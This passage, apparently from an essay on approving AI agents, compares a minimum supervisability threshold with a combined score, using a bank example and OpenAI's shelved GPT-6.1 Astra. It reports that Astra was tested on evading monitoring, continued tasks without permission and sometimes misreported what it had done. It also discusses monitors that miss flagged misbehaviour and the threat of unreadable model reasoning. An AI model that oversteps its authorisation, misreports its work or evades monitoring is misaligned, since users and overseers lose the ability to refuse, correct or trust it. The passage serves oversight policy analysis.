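OpenAI had several reasons for going ahead. The worst findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also added monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

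Better behaviour can compensate for weaker monitoring, but only while the behaviour stays better. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and a monitor misses 20% of these cases, so 20 get through. If Astra misbehaves in only 50 tasks but the monitor misses 40%, 20 still get through. But if a training mistake made either model misbehave in 500 tasks, the monitor would miss 100 cases with Sol and 200 with Astra. Like agent A, Astra would be as good as the alternative in normal operation and worse in a breakdown. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the halved number of flags is also as hard to interpret as a fall in the analysts' overrides.

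Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" for anything regarding safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

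The second model's faults were partly failures of supervisability, since users could not rely on it to describe its work accurately or to give them a chance to refuse. OpenAI seems to have treated these faults as disqualifying, whereas it accepted a loss of monitorability that it thought other safeguards could offset. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this reflects a consistent policy, because OpenAI again made the approval decision itself.

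### A minimum or a score

An approval body can build such a choice into its rules in two ways. It can set a minimum level of supervisability and refuse any system below it, however well the system performs. Or it can combine supervisability and performance in a single score, so that enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. The expected-cost comparison between A and B is a score of this kind.

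A score uses more of the evidence than a minimum does. If the minimum requires analysts to stop a fault within three hours, the committee must refuse an agent whose faults take three hours and five minutes to stop, even if it would save $5 million a year. A minimum also gives the vendor no reason to improve on it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest composite measures that include the expected cost of different kinds of errors, which would at least make the committee state how much it cares about each kind.

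But it is easy to manipulate a score to favor approval. The bank can measure the difference between 1.0% and 1.1% precisely, while the probability of a breakdown is largely a guess. The head of payments could get A approved by arguing that breakdowns happen in 15% of years instead of 25%, without showing that A is easy to supervise. With a large enough performance gain, even an agent that nobody can stop could pass. A minimum based on the largest acceptable loss doesn't require an estimate of how likely a breakdown is.

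Competition between developers is another reason for a common minimum. According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about its use of looped Transformers, a reportedly more efficient design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If each company used its own score instead, each could justify giving up a little more monitorability to keep up with the others.

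The minimum is hard to set. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says it is unclear what level would be enough to ensure safety in a given domain. A bank can at least derive its minimum from the loss it is willing to accept. If it caps losses at $5 million per breakdown and a broken agent loses $720,000 a day, the analysts must be able to stop the agent in just under seven days. A fails this test, while B and the version that retrains weekly pass. The committee can then choose between those two by expected cost, which favors the weekly version unless breakdowns are very frequent. Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone, because the committee needs the uncertain probability of a breakdown only to choose between agents whose worst losses it can accept.

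A strict minimum can still do harm if every available agent fails it and the current process is worse. Suppose another bank's staff make 400 errors a day and agent A is the only one available. Refusing A would cost that bank $29.2 million a year, about twice the loss from a breakdown. The committee could instead let A decide a third of the payments. If the errors fell in proportion, a 20-day breakdown would cost $4.8 million, just under the cap, and the bank would still save about $9.7 million a year.
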